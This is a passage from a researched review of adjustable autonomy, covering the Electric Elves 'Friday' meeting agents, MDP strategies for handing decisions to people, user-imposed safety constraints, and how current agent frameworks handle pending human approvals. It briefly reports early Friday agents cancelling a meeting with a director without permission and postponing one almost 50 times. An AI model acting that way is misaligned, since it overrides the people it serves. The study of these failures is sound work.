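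An MDP also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but Friday can't observe its user's intentions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) uses a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent sees only clues to the state. A robot exploring tunnels decides at each moment whether to carry on or ask a remote operator for help. It can't observe the operator's expertise or whether asking would help, so it estimates both from its recent history.

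Friday's designers had to supply its probabilities, but Jiang and colleagues trained their policy on data from 134 simulated missions, whose simulated operators were modelled on real novices and experts. They compared it with a fixed rule that sends an alert if, for example, the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. In simulation and in trials with people and a physical robot, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and sent fewer unnecessary alerts than the rule. It also helped novices without making experts perform worse.

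The robot's model improves on Friday's by learning whether help is useful, whereas Friday's treats every reply as correct. The robot's model is weaker on late answers. If the robot asks, gets no help and stays stuck, it earns a reward of 1 because the request was justified. Friday's model would penalize the team for the time spent waiting. The robot also has no D, so it cannot make the wait less harmful.

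### Rules from the user

A policy is optimal only for the probabilities and rewards in the agent's model, and users often know things about themselves that the designers don't. Few users could express that knowledge as a transition probability. An agent might learn it from experience, but only after making many decisions without it. Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, therefore let users impose four types of safety constraints, which forbid or require particular states or actions.

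Some Friday users forbade any state in which a meeting starts at noon, which stopped their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. A user who knows she always answers when she is in her office at the start of a meeting can forbid every action except "ask" in that state. The policy must have zero probability of ever reaching a forbidden state and a probability of 1 of reaching a required one. Constraints on actions work the same way, but apply to a combination of state and action.

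#### How a rule spreads backward

A ban can affect decisions made long before the time it applies to. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30 and the agent, Friday, can postpone it only in steps of 15 minutes. The user has forbidden meetings at noon. She has also told Friday that once it has moved a meeting, it must not decide for her or keep people waiting past the new start time.

1. If Friday moves the meeting to 11:45 and she is still silent then, her second rule leaves only another postponement.
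2. That postponement leads to noon, so her first rule forbids it. Friday has no permitted action left, and the 11:45 state itself becomes forbidden.
3. Moving the meeting at 11:30 might lead to that state, so Friday can't do that either. It has to decide or wait.

Each rule is reasonable, but together they forbid the first postponement, even if there is only a 1% chance that she stays silent until 11:45. Constraints are absolute, so the agent doesn't weigh a small risk of breaking one against a large benefit.

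Scerri and colleagues extend value iteration so that the value of a state has three parts, ⟨F, N, U⟩. F records whether the policy might break a ban from this state onwards, N is the set of requirements the policy is certain to meet, and U is the usual expected utility. In each round, F becomes true if the state or action breaks a ban, or if F is true for any state that might follow. N contains the requirements met immediately, plus any that the policy will meet from every possible next state.

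When comparing actions, the agent first tries to avoid breaking bans, then to meet more requirements, and considers expected utility last. It therefore prefers an action with an expected utility of 20 that breaks no ban to one with an expected utility of 90 that might. The ordering gives no preference between two actions that each meet a requirement the other misses.

#### What the theorems guarantee

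Scerri and colleagues prove two theorems about this algorithm. An agent that follows the resulting policy from a given state has zero probability of breaking a ban if and only if F is false in that state. The agent is certain to meet every requirement if and only if N contains them all. To prove the theorem about bans, they sort the states by the fewest steps in which the agent could break one, then show that the algorithm marks the states at distance zero, those one step away, and so on.

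The theorems don't guarantee that an acceptable policy exists. If a ban and a requirement conflict, the agent obeys the ban, though a designer can reverse that priority. The agent can also use F and N to detect the conflict and notify the user. The algorithm counts a requirement as unmet unless the agent is certain to satisfy it within some finite number of steps. If a user requires Friday to obtain her answer, for example, a policy that could keep postponing forever doesn't meet the requirement, even if it would succeed with probability 1 in the long run.

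The guarantee for bans depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so a bad estimate of the user's response time can't undermine it. That is reassuring, because those estimates are rough. However, the guarantee can be undermined if the model omits a possible transition. For example, if another attendee's agent can move the meeting to noon and the model leaves that out, Friday's policy may satisfy the theorem and the user may still lose her lunch break.

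Constraints also made planning faster. Scerri and colleagues combined the rules of all the Electric Elves users into a set of ten and applied them to a meeting model with 2,760 states. The rules eliminated 1,180 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from 3.3 to 2.5. Because the agent could skip what the rules excluded, planning took 28% less time, including the time spent working out their effects. In an enlarged model with 4,400 states, the reduction was 53%.

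No single user could or would supply ten rules, so an agent has to work from an incomplete list. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that doesn't know which side effects its user would object to. Their algorithm aims to ask about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that there isn't one. If a Friday agent's user is on the road, each question could take another hour to answer, so the agent would have to start asking well before the meeting.

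## What did the Electric Elves deployment and experiments show?

The Electric Elves researchers tested their meeting model in their own research group. Scerri and colleagues report that the personal agents, called Fridays, ran around the clock for ten users from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Between five and ten agents were usually running, and visitors sometimes got a temporary one. Some users had fewer than 20 monitored meetings and others had more than 250.

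For most users, about half of these meetings were delayed. Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own, and users made the rest. Friday therefore moved about a quarter or more of a typical user's meetings without her instruction. If Friday moved the same meeting several times, the researchers counted it once.

These rates are high, but they don't measure how often Friday bought time for a decision. The delayed meetings include regular ones that people cancelled, for instance because they were travelling. Friday made some of the autonomous delays after asking and getting no answer, and others without asking at all. Some postponements may only have given a late user time to reach the room.

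### What the researchers measured

Scerri and colleagues counted the messages between agents, the meetings monitored, the meetings delayed, and the actions Friday took for each meeting. They also recorded the results of the speaker auctions. They did not run a controlled comparison, such as a month with Friday agents and a month without them, so we can't tell from the counts how many meetings would have started late anyway, or whether people postponed more once an agent would do it for them.

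The counts also omit the two losses that matter most in the model: the time colleagues spent waiting in a meeting room without news, and the disruption when Friday needlessly postponed a meeting and its user then arrived on time. With records of both, the researchers could have checked whether the postponements were worth the disruption they caused.

They describe daily life with the agents instead of giving such records. Group members sent very few emails to say they would be late, because the Fridays passed on the news. Nobody had to write to the group to recruit a speaker for the research meeting. Users ordered lunch through their agents so often that the owner of a local sandwich shop talked about marketing to computers. Most users felt comfortable with their agents, although some began arriving a minute or two early so that Friday would not move the meeting.

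The system plausibly saved people some effort, since they kept using it for months. But three of the nine users named in the paper's chart of meetings, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, also wrote the paper. People who have built an agent are likely to forgive its mistakes and to know how to work around them.

### Did the early failures come back?

After the MDP replaced the decision trees, the Fridays never repeated any of the four early failures, such as the cancelled meeting with the director. Scerri and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for the new design. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

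This evidence is weaker for some failures than for others. The new model banned a fourth postponement, so no agent could move a meeting almost 50 times again, and the absence of that failure shows only that the ban worked. The wrongful cancellations are a better test, because the new model still allowed Friday to cancel a meeting. The model heavily penalized wrongful cancellations, which made asking the user first the better choice, and Friday could postpone the meeting if it needed more time for an answer.

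Several months without a disaster is also only limited statistical evidence that disasters were rare. If the MDP version handled all of the nearly 700 meetings, and each had the same independent chance of a disaster, then seeing none would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 1 in 230. That may be a great improvement on the decision trees, but the researchers don't say how many meetings the earlier period included, so nobody can calculate the earlier rate.

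They also note that whether Friday made the best possible choice depended partly on its user's opinion, which is subjective. They therefore call the agents' decisions reasonable, though not always optimal.

### Six situations

The researchers also checked whether Friday behaved as their expected-utility model predicted. They considered a small meeting in which the user plays an active part and a large one in which she mostly listens, with the user in her office, away from the department or already at the meeting place. For each of the six combinations, they calculated the value of four strategies from their estimates of response times and costs, then compared the results with the strategy that the MDP followed. They used only cases where the user stays in one place, because the simpler expected-utility model can't represent movement.

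The table gives their figures, with the best value in each row in bold.

| Situation | Decide at once (A) | Ask and wait (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, postpone, then decide (HDA) | MDP's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | **42.05** | DDHDA |
| Small meeting, away | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | **31.4** | 28.0 | DDHA |
| Small meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | **39.2** | 39.1 | HA |
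| Large meeting, in her office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | **30.74** | 30.65 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, away | **14.6** | −2 × 10¹⁷ | **14.6** | 7.7 | DDHA |
| Large meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | **25.1** | 23.5 | HA |

In every row, asking the user and then deciding is worth at least as much as deciding at once, and usually far more. For a small meeting with the user in her office, giving her a limited time to answer raises the value by 27.1. Adding a postponement between the request and Friday's decision raises it by another 0.15. In the other five situations, adding the postponement lowers the value by 0.09 to 6.9.

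The losses are largest when the user is away, because she usually hasn't answered by the time the postponement is due, and it then delays the team to give her extra time that she probably won't use. When she is in her office, she has usually answered by then, so an unnecessary D in the plan does little harm.

The enormous negative values for asking and waiting come from the exponential wait cost, which keeps multiplying for as long as the user is silent. They are not measured losses, and keeping a group of colleagues waiting would not do harm on the scale of 10¹⁷. The safe conclusion is that an agent shouldn't wait without a limit when this cost grows faster than the user is likely to reply.

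The first column also shows that deciding at once is worth almost the same wherever the user is. This implies that Friday's guess is no better when she is in the meeting room than when she is across town. A real Friday could detect her arrival with its sensors, so the model probably undervalues deciding at once in the two situations where she is already there.

#### How good is the match?

Scerri and colleagues say that, if postponements at the start of a strategy are ignored, the model and the MDP match exactly except for a slight discrepancy in the first situation. Without those postponements, the first strategy becomes HDA and the other five become HA. These are also the strategies that score highest in the model, if the tie for the large meeting goes to HA. The first situation therefore matches too, so it isn't clear from the figures what the slight discrepancy was.

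Setting aside the initial postponements removes nearly all the time-buying from the comparison, because eight of the nine postponements in the six MDP strategies come at the start. In a comparison of complete strategies, the MDP followed the model's top-ranked strategy in only two situations, both with the user already at the meeting place. In three others, the model ranked HA above HDA, while the MDP postponed the meeting twice before asking the user.

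The model could not have produced those opening postponements, because its formal definition requires a strategy to start with a transfer of control, which excludes DDHA. Friday also has no reason under the model to postpone before asking. The model assumes that decision quality is constant and that asking has no downside, and the user can't answer a question she hasn't received. Under these assumptions, an agent should ask immediately, even if it postpones the meeting at the same time.

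The researchers say the MDP postpones first to reduce its uncertainty. Ten minutes later, Friday may have much better information about where its user is heading, and may not need to bother her at all. The table is consistent with this, since all four strategies that start with postponements are for a user who is in her office or away, and neither of the two for a user at the meeting place starts that way. But a postponement also gives an absent user time to get to the meeting, which directly reduces the penalty for her lateness in the MDP. That would produce the same pattern, so the six strategies can't distinguish between the two explanations.

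The model matched Friday's behavior in fewer respects than claimed. It correctly predicted that Friday would ask before deciding, that it would eventually take back control, and that no single strategy would suit every situation, but it did not predict when Friday would postpone. Because the researchers built the MDP as a detailed version of the model, agreement between the two shows that the software did roughly what its designers intended. It does not test whether their estimates of people were right.

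Scerri and colleagues also plotted how many actions Friday took for each real meeting, leaving out "wait", on a chart that runs from 0 to 12. The counts varied widely, which is further evidence that Friday wasn't repeating one fixed routine. But the chart doesn't distinguish requests from postponements, and it covers only the part of each strategy that Friday carried out before someone made the decision.

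### When does Friday ask most?

The estimates that went into the MDP were rough, so it matters how much Friday's behaviour depends on them. Scerri and colleagues changed one weight in the reward function at a time, calculated a new policy over the 2,800 states, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, postpone, or announce that its user was or wasn't attending. Every state counts equally, however rarely it occurs, so a rise in the number of "ask" states doesn't necessarily mean that a user gets more messages.

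#### Raising the change cost

As the change cost increased, the number of states in which Friday asked the user rose and then fell, a pattern the researchers say they had not seen reported before. Friday needs the user most when the change cost is intermediate. When the cost is very low, a mistaken postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone, and when the cost is very high, Friday can be sure that it shouldn't move the meeting.

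An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the user is equally likely to arrive on time or 15 minutes late. If she is late and the meeting hasn't moved, her colleagues lose 30 units of value. Moving the meeting by 15 minutes is equally disruptive whether or not she is late. If Friday doesn't have her answer, it must either move the meeting or accept an expected loss of 15 units. Her answer lets it move the meeting only if she will be late.

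| Change cost | Expected loss without her answer | Expected loss with her answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 28 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 30 or more | 15 | 15 | 0 |

If interrupting her costs 3, Friday should ask only when the change cost is between 6 and 24. Her answer is most valuable when the change cost is 15, where Friday's two options would otherwise be equally good.

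Unlike requests, postponements didn't peak. In the researchers' test, as the change cost rose, Friday postponed the meeting in fewer states and announced in more states that the user wasn't attending. A high change cost therefore gives a late user less time to arrive before Friday tells her colleagues to start without her.

#### Raising the wait cost

The harm done by keeping colleagues waiting had a similar effect on how often Friday asked the user for a decision, but for a different reason. When waiting does little harm, Friday's mistakes are minor and it doesn't need help. When waiting does a lot of harm, its mistakes are serious and the user's answer would be valuable, but Friday can't risk a slow reply, so it acts alone even though its decision may be poor.

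The same example can show this if we keep the change cost at 10 and vary w, the loss from a 15-minute wait. The user's answer is worth nothing while w is below 10, because moving the meeting is then never worthwhile. Its value rises to 5 when w reaches 20 and stays there. If getting the answer keeps colleagues waiting for a minute and a half on average, a loss of w/10, asking is worthwhile only when w is between 12.5 and 50. Above 50, the answer is still worth 5, but the loss from waiting for it is greater.

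Friday postponed the meeting in more states as the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting rose, but all of the increase came in states where it had already postponed twice. A third postponement was normally not worthwhile, but it became so once that penalty was high enough.

#### How much do errors in the estimates matter?

The deployed Fridays used a weight of 2 for the change cost and 1 for the wait cost. Small changes to the change-cost weight hardly affected the policy, and small changes to the wait-cost weight hardly affected when Friday asked. The policy was also stable around the deployed setting of 0.25 for a third weight, which represents the value of holding the meeting without the user. Elsewhere in its range, this weight had much larger effects because it changes both the benefit of an announcement and the quality of Friday's judgement.

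These results are reassuring for the Electric Elves, but the researchers varied the weights separately, so the tests don't rule out problems when several weights are wrong at once. Some parts of the ranges were also unstable, so a designer who uses the same model for a different kind of team would have to repeat the tests.

In another test, Scerri and colleagues varied the user's mean response time and the cost of contacting her. Friday asked her for decisions in fewer states when replies were slower or the cost was higher, as it should. Response time made little difference over most of its range, but the number of requests dropped quickly around a certain point, which depended on the cost of a request. The researchers explain that Friday's decisions were usually worse than the user's by a similar amount, so the growing cost of waiting overtook that difference in many states at about the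 same response time. Near such a point, a modest error in the estimated response time could make an agent that would usually ask do so only seldom.

### Random groups of decision-makers

The researchers generated artificial problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to test whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office. Each decision-maker had a random but constant decision quality and a random response rate. One agent in each group could answer instantly but made worse decisions than the others. The wait cost rose exponentially at a rate that differed between problems, and the size and cost of a postponement were random. The researchers then found the best strategy for each problem.

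In 70% of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. Its length depended on how fast the wait cost grew:

- **Slow growth.** Most of the best strategies had a single step, in which the agent handed the decision to the best decision-maker and waited.
- **Fast growth.** Most had two steps. The agent gave the best decision-maker a brief chance to answer, then took control back and decided.
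- **Growth in between.** Lengths varied much more. At one intermediate rate, they ranged from one step to eight, and no single length accounted for more than 35% of the strategies.

The 70% figure supports planning beyond the first handover, but it doesn't measure how often postponing helps, because it also counts strategies like HA, which has two transfers of control and no postponement. Scerri and colleagues say that the best strategies often included several coordination changes, but they don't give a separate figure for these. They also don't report how much the longer strategies gained over the best short one. In the six situations, the only gain from inserting a D was 0.15.

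The percentage also depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew their random numbers. A sample with more slow-growing wait costs would have produced more one-step strategies. With groups of up to 25 decision-makers, an agent also has many more people to try in turn than a Friday had, which could choose only between its user and itself.

Scerri and colleagues also found some support in an experiment from outside their group. Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling robots remotely and measured how performance fell as the operator gave the robot less attention. Scerri and colleagues represented steering by hand as H and full autonomy as A. When the operator only set waypoints, they kept H but gave it a lower wait cost and a slightly lower decision quality. When the robot could also choose its own waypoints within a region of interest, they used HDH, because they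 counted freeing the operator from setting every waypoint as a coordination change.

The model's curves had the same general shape as the measured ones, and in both, the more autonomous robots were less affected by neglect. This suggests that the ideas apply beyond meetings. But the researchers chose how to represent each control system after the results were known, and compared only the shapes of the curves.

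### The presenter auction

The auctions for a speaker at the weekly research meeting were simpler and show when an agent can do without this planning. Members' Fridays bid on their behalf, stating whether each person was able and willing to give the talk. Bids arrived over several days, and some people never bid. The auctioneer agent had to decide when to stop waiting, because choosing late left the speaker little time to prepare, while choosing early might miss a better bid or a preference of the human team leader.

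Scerri and colleagues list seven auctions. Nine people could bid, but the number of bids ranged from four to nine, so the agent often closed an auction without hearing from everyone. The agent chose the speaker by itself in five auctions, and people chose in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. One of the speakers the agent chose had bid as willing but not capable. The researchers present this as a sign of flexibility, but they don't report how the talk went.

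The auction model had no D, because the harm of moving the research meeting would have outweighed the benefit. D was also less necessary there, because the auction opened days before the meeting and the agent could wait for some of that time without changing anyone's plans.

The auctions also resembled one another. The meeting was the same each week, so the wait cost hardly changed, and differences in how quickly individuals bid tended to cancel out across the group. One fixed strategy is enough under these conditions, so the researchers replaced the auction's MDP code with three lines that implemented the strategy eA. This strategy leaves the decision open for a calculated time, then the agent decides. The new code measured decision quality by the number of bids received.

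They replayed the logs of three real auctions to compare the two versions. The table shows how much of the available time was left when each version closed the auction.

| Auction | Bids | Time left under the MDP | Time left under the three lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August | 8 | 29% | 23% |

Both versions produced the same result, and the researchers describe the closing times as within a few hours of each other. The largest difference is six percentage points of the auction's length, which is just under six hours for a four-day auction, as in their illustration, and about ten hours for a week-long one. The closing times differed because the MDP reacted more to individual bids. This made no practical difference for choosing a speaker several days ahead, although three auctions are a small sample.

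The paper gives inconsistent dates for the auctions. Its list of seven auctions dates them to 2001, but its comparison of closing times dates three of the same auctions to 2000, with matching days and numbers of bids. The year 2000 is almost certainly right, since the deployment ran from June to December of that year. The list also gives 3 August for two auctions with different winners, which is probably another misprint.

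## Can the team keep working while a person decides?

While a person decides, the team can hold back only the work that needs the answer and carry on with the rest. A postponement holds up everyone, including teammates whose work doesn't depend on the answer.

Suppose the user can't come to the three o'clock meeting, so a colleague will present her results. She has run two analyses, and Friday has to find out which one he should show. She is driving and may not reply for a while. The agenda has four items.

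| Item, in the agreed order | Minutes | What the group needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Her results | 20 | Her choice of analysis |
| Plan for the next experiment | 15 | Her results |
| Budget | 15 | Nothing |
| Room bookings | 10 | Nothing |

This is a small *task graph*, a description of which tasks need the output of which others. One item needs her answer, a second needs the result of the first, and the other two don't depend on anything else. In the agreed order, the group has nothing to do from 3:00 until she replies. If Friday moves the budget and the room bookings to the front, the group has 25 minutes of work that doesn't need her. If she replies by 3:25, the meeting still ends at 4:00. If she replies at 3:35, the group sits idle for ten minutes and finishes at 4:10. If the meeting were postponed by 15 minutes instead, it could not end before 4:15, however quickly she answered.

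In the earlier figures, her decision is worth 100 and Friday's is worth 40, each idle minute subtracts 2, and her response time is memoryless with a mean of m minutes. If the group reorders the agenda and then waits for her, it can expect m × e^(−25/m) idle minutes. At a mean of 20 minutes, that is 5.7 minutes, so the strategy is worth 88.5, compared with 71.1 for postponing and then waiting. At a mean of an hour, Friday should reorder the agenda and decide for itself at 3:25 if she hasn't answered. That is worth 60.4, compared with 43.3 for postponing and then deciding.

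These values hold only if nobody minds the new order. A colleague who came only for the results, or who planned to join at 3:35 for the budget, will mind. The agreed order is a coordination constraint, so changing it is a D and, like any D, has a change cost. When the tasks have no agreed order, the agents can work on whatever is ready without a D.

### Ask first, then work

The order of asking and working matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives a formula for an agent that has x steps of independent work and needs an answer from a person who is free in any given step with probability a. If the agent asks at once and works while it waits, its expected finishing time is

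**x + (1 − a)^x / a.**

The second term is the expected idle time after the other work runs out. With a = 0.25 and no other work, the agent waits four steps on average. With two steps of other work, it finishes after 4.25 steps on average, so the work adds only a quarter of a step. If the agent waited for the answer before starting that work, it would need six steps on average.

Having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner, because a person can answer while the agent works, whereas searching for the answer itself takes time away from that work. In one worked case in the paper, an agent with nothing else to do should search its records first and ask only if the search fails. If it has a single unit of other work, it should ask immediately. It can still search if the person turns out to be busy, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

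### Working ahead on a guess

At 3:25 the group has run out of independent items. It could wait, or it could plan the next experiment on the assumption that she will choose the first analysis. If the guess is right, the group has done 15 minutes of work that it would otherwise still have to do. If the guess is wrong, the group must throw the plan away and spend a further U minutes undoing what followed from it.

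Let r be the chance that the guess is right, and suppose that the group would otherwise have been idle for the whole 15 minutes. Working ahead saves time on average when 15r is greater than U(1 − r), which means that

**r > U / (15 + U).**

If undoing the plan takes five minutes, a guess with a 25% chance of being right is good enough. If someone has already ordered equipment and needs an hour to sort out the return, the guess must be at least 80% likely to be right. So it makes sense to draft a plan on a shaky guess, but not to order equipment on one. The formula leaves out the time spent on discarded planning because the group had nothing better to do. Otherwise, that time would be a loss too.

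### Suspending one role among 80 aircraft

In a meeting, Friday can see the whole agenda, but in a large team nobody sees every task, so it isn't obvious which agent should notice that a task needs a person. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, studied this problem using a simulated team of 80 unmanned aircraft and two human decision-makers, who were also simulated.

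The design makes each piece of coordination, such as finding an aircraft for a task, a separate role rather than part of one large protocol. Agents can then reason about a particular role, look for signs that its coordination is failing, and judge whether a person's input would help. A mobile agent, a program that moves from one team member to another, carries the problem and a transfer-of-control strategy. It tries to get a decision from one of the humans. If none responds with one, the agent by default decides itself, so the role isn't blocked forever.

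The team could also suspend the allocation of a role, leaving it empty while a decision was pending rather than refilling it at once as STEAM's agents do. Aircraft whose own roles don't depend on the empty one need not stop. In the meeting example, this is like postponing one agenda item and continuing with the others.

Scerri and colleagues describe their results as initial and conclude that people can take responsibility for key coordination decisions without slow responses putting the coordination at risk. The simulation supports this only to the extent that its simulated humans resemble real ones. A programmer sets how fast they answer and how good their answers are, and the value of asking depends most on these two factors. The simulation is better evidence that a system of requests, suspensions and defaults can run in a team of that size than that it would help real commanders.

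### What current agent systems do with a pending question

Many agents now run on large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. Developers often make these agents stop and wait for a person's approval before doing something risky, such as cancelling an order. The person may take a minute or a week to answer, so the frameworks for building these agents have had to allow for slow replies.

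LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. When a step calls for an interrupt, the software saves the state of the graph and waits indefinitely. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a similar arrangement in the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers. The run stops before the sensitive action and returns a list of pending approvals, along with a state that the developer can store and resume later. By contrast, *Nexus* (2026) describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices in which an agent can do other things while it waits for a reply.

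| | LangGraph | OpenAI's Agents SDK | *Nexus* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the state saved? | Yes | Yes, if the developer stores it | Background work doesn't survive a crash |
| Does other work continue? | The graph waits, though several parallel branches may have questions open | The run waits, even if the request came from an agent nested inside it | Yes, if it doesn't depend on the answer |
| Is there a time limit? | No | No general one | Yes |
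| What happens when time runs out? | Does not apply | For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises blocking the action | The agent must not treat silence as approval |

The example in *Nexus* is a small version of the task graph. An agent can fetch a customer's history while a confirmation request is open, but any action that needs consent has to wait. The two better-known frameworks are better at preserving questions, which can stay open after the program that sent them has stopped. A developer can get both advantages by splitting the work into separate runs, so that one can pause while the others continue, but then has to work out which tasks depend on which.

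LangGraph can also send teammates the same warning twice if a developer puts the message just before the pause. When the person answers, the software restarts the paused step from its beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs again. LangChain recommends moving such actions to a separate step or making them harmless to repeat. It also advises agents to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, because these may have changed. Rechecking is also needed if the team has reordered its work in the meantime.

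#### A wait that costs the computer nothing

Developers have put much of their effort into reducing the computing resources that agents use while waiting for a person. Cloudflare, which runs cloud services, offers an approval step that can last months or years without keeping an agent running. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages from agents to people, keeps the agent running during the wait only for permissions and urgent questions. For other requests, the agent saves its state and shuts down until the reply restarts it.

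*The Agent Board* (2026) compares how many turns an agent uses when it repeatedly checks for a person's answer and when it blocks until the answer arrives. A turn is one call to the model, with whatever tools it uses. An agent that checks every p seconds during a wait of T seconds uses T/p turns. An agent that posts its question on a shared board and then blocks uses one turn to post and one to resume, however long the wait. If the person takes an hour to reply, checking once a minute takes 60 turns and blocking takes two.

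The agent that asked then loses nothing by waiting, but this does not reduce miscoordination, because the colleagues in the meeting room are no better off if Friday uses no computing power while it waits. The board improves on a plain pause by notifying other agents of new posts. Its rules resemble STEAM's reasoning about what teammates already know. Each agent gets one notification per post, no agent is notified of its own post, and the board skips a task that already records the event. LangChain and OpenAI describe no automatic notice of this kind, so developers who want one must build it.

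#### When nobody answers

When a time limit ran out, the Fridays decided for themselves, whereas current systems mostly treat it as a refusal. In *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, an example from Temporal, which makes software for long-running processes, a model proposes an action and the program waits for approval if the action looks risky. If the person rejects the action or the time runs out, the program cancels it. The timer keeps running through crashes and restarts. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a scientific-agent system that never automatically approves high-risk confirmations or permission requests, however much autonomy the user has granted. A worker process in that system can check whether anybody is there to answer and stop spending money if nobody is.

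Refusal is a sensible default when a wrong action would do serious harm, as when a Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the director. But refusal can also disrupt the team. If three other agents need the action's result, refusing it when the time limit expires turns a delay into a failed role, when postponing the action or reordering the work might have kept the activity going.

A user can also supply the default in advance. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes one in which the agent must ask the user's colleagues who is supposed to order a cab. If nobody replies within three minutes, the agent orders one itself. In the notation of transfer-of-control strategies, this is H(3)A. The user, who knows the stakes, chooses both the time limit and the fallback.

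### Experiments with late answers

Several of the controlled studies described here separate the effect of delay from the effect of the advice, but none measures the whole problem, in which a real person answers late while teammates with linked roles wait.

A case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* comes closest to testing this. Four language-model agents each handled a purchase for the same manager. Each agent had to pick the cheapest supplier, out of four, that could deliver in time, but it didn't know the latest acceptable delivery date. It could search old documents for the date or ask the manager, and it had two steps of work that didn't need the date. The manager was a script that always gave the right answer, and it was available in every step in one condition and in a quarter of the steps in the other.

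Under one of the rules tested, every agent asked the manager and never searched, so the manager gave the same four pieces of information whether prompt or scarce, and only the timing changed. With a scarce manager, the average total cost rose from 13.4 to 42.1 in one set of ten trials and to 46.6 in another. Questions and answers account for 2.4 of each total and time for the rest, so the average purchase took 2.75 steps with a prompt manager and 10 to 11 with a scarce one. A policy that coordinated the agents' questions and let them search reduced the cost with a scarce manager to 31.5 when the search cost was low and 40.3 when it was high.

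The agents chose the right supplier every time, so delay made the purchases later but no worse. This follows from the design, because the agents had to wait until they knew the date before making the final choice. The purchases were also independent of one another rather than parts of a joint activity, so one agent's open question could delay another agent only by occupying the manager.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested the opposite case, in which an agent carries on with everything. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 task variants, then supplied it in a message at a chosen point, measured against the usual length of a run with complete instructions. The agents could not ask for the information, and the message was always true and the same, so only its timing varied. The table shows how often at least one of three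 attempts succeeded, for two kinds of missing information on two sets of tasks, MCP-Atlas (using software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code).

| When the information arrived | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Data source, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Data source, SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
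| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, an agent that learned its goal late did no better than one that never learned it. According to the abstract, it is true more generally that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. But on SWE-Bench Pro, even agents that got the latest message scored 12 to 25 percentage points higher than agents that got none. Each column rests on only 18 to 28 pairings of a model with a task, so the small reversals within a column mean little. On a third set of tasks, agents failed so often that timing barely affected success rates, but the share of actions before the message that the fully informed agent never took rose from zero to 22% as the message came later.

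Gulati and colleagues explain the losses with a bound. Let C be the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. A late answer then has at most 1 − C of the value it would have had at the start. If 12 of an agent's first 20 actions depended on a guess about the goal, at most 40% of the value is left. An agent that did only work that didn't depend on the answer while it waited would keep C at zero. They assumed this bound and did not measure it, but it fits the contrast with the purchasing agents, which lost only time.

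*Are we collaborative yet?* (2026) tested real people in a study of networks that protect privacy by delaying messages. Participants answered questions with delayed help. When the delay averaged ten seconds, they finished hardly any sooner than people who had no help. The study separates the effect of delay from the effect of advice, but its participants were waiting for help instead of giving it, and the delays were far shorter than the wait when a phone message goes unanswered.

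Linked roles appear in studies where the slow party is a model. In *ROAR* (2026), which has agents play shooting games, every model scored lower on the cooperative level when the game kept running while the models thought, and scores fell more there than on any other level. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), agents stood idle while a central planner took about 20 seconds per decision, and the idle share grew with team size. A person who takes five minutes would presumably hurt the performance of such a team more, but neither study tested this.

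*HAS-Bench* (2026) varied how much say the human had in coding and research tasks. Average results improved as the human's say increased, though not on every task, and the paper suggests timing may be part of the reason. Because the comparison changed both how much the human contributed and when, it can't show how much a slow reply hurts results.

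## What can make buying time backfire?

The examples so far assume that Friday knows roughly how quickly its user replies and that no other agent is changing the same plan. If either assumption is wrong, buying time can do more harm than a poor guess would.

### Misjudging the user

Suppose Friday estimates that its user takes 20 minutes on average to reply, but today the true average is two hours. As before, her decision is worth 100 and Friday's is worth 40, each minute of waiting subtracts 2, and a 15-minute postponement subtracts 10. Friday postpones the meeting and then waits for her, expecting a value of 71.1. The true expected value is −121.8, which is 161.8 less than the team would have got if Friday had decided at once. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If Friday estimates two hours for a user who averages 20 minutes, it decides at once and the team gets 40 instead of an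 expected 71.1, a loss of 31.1.

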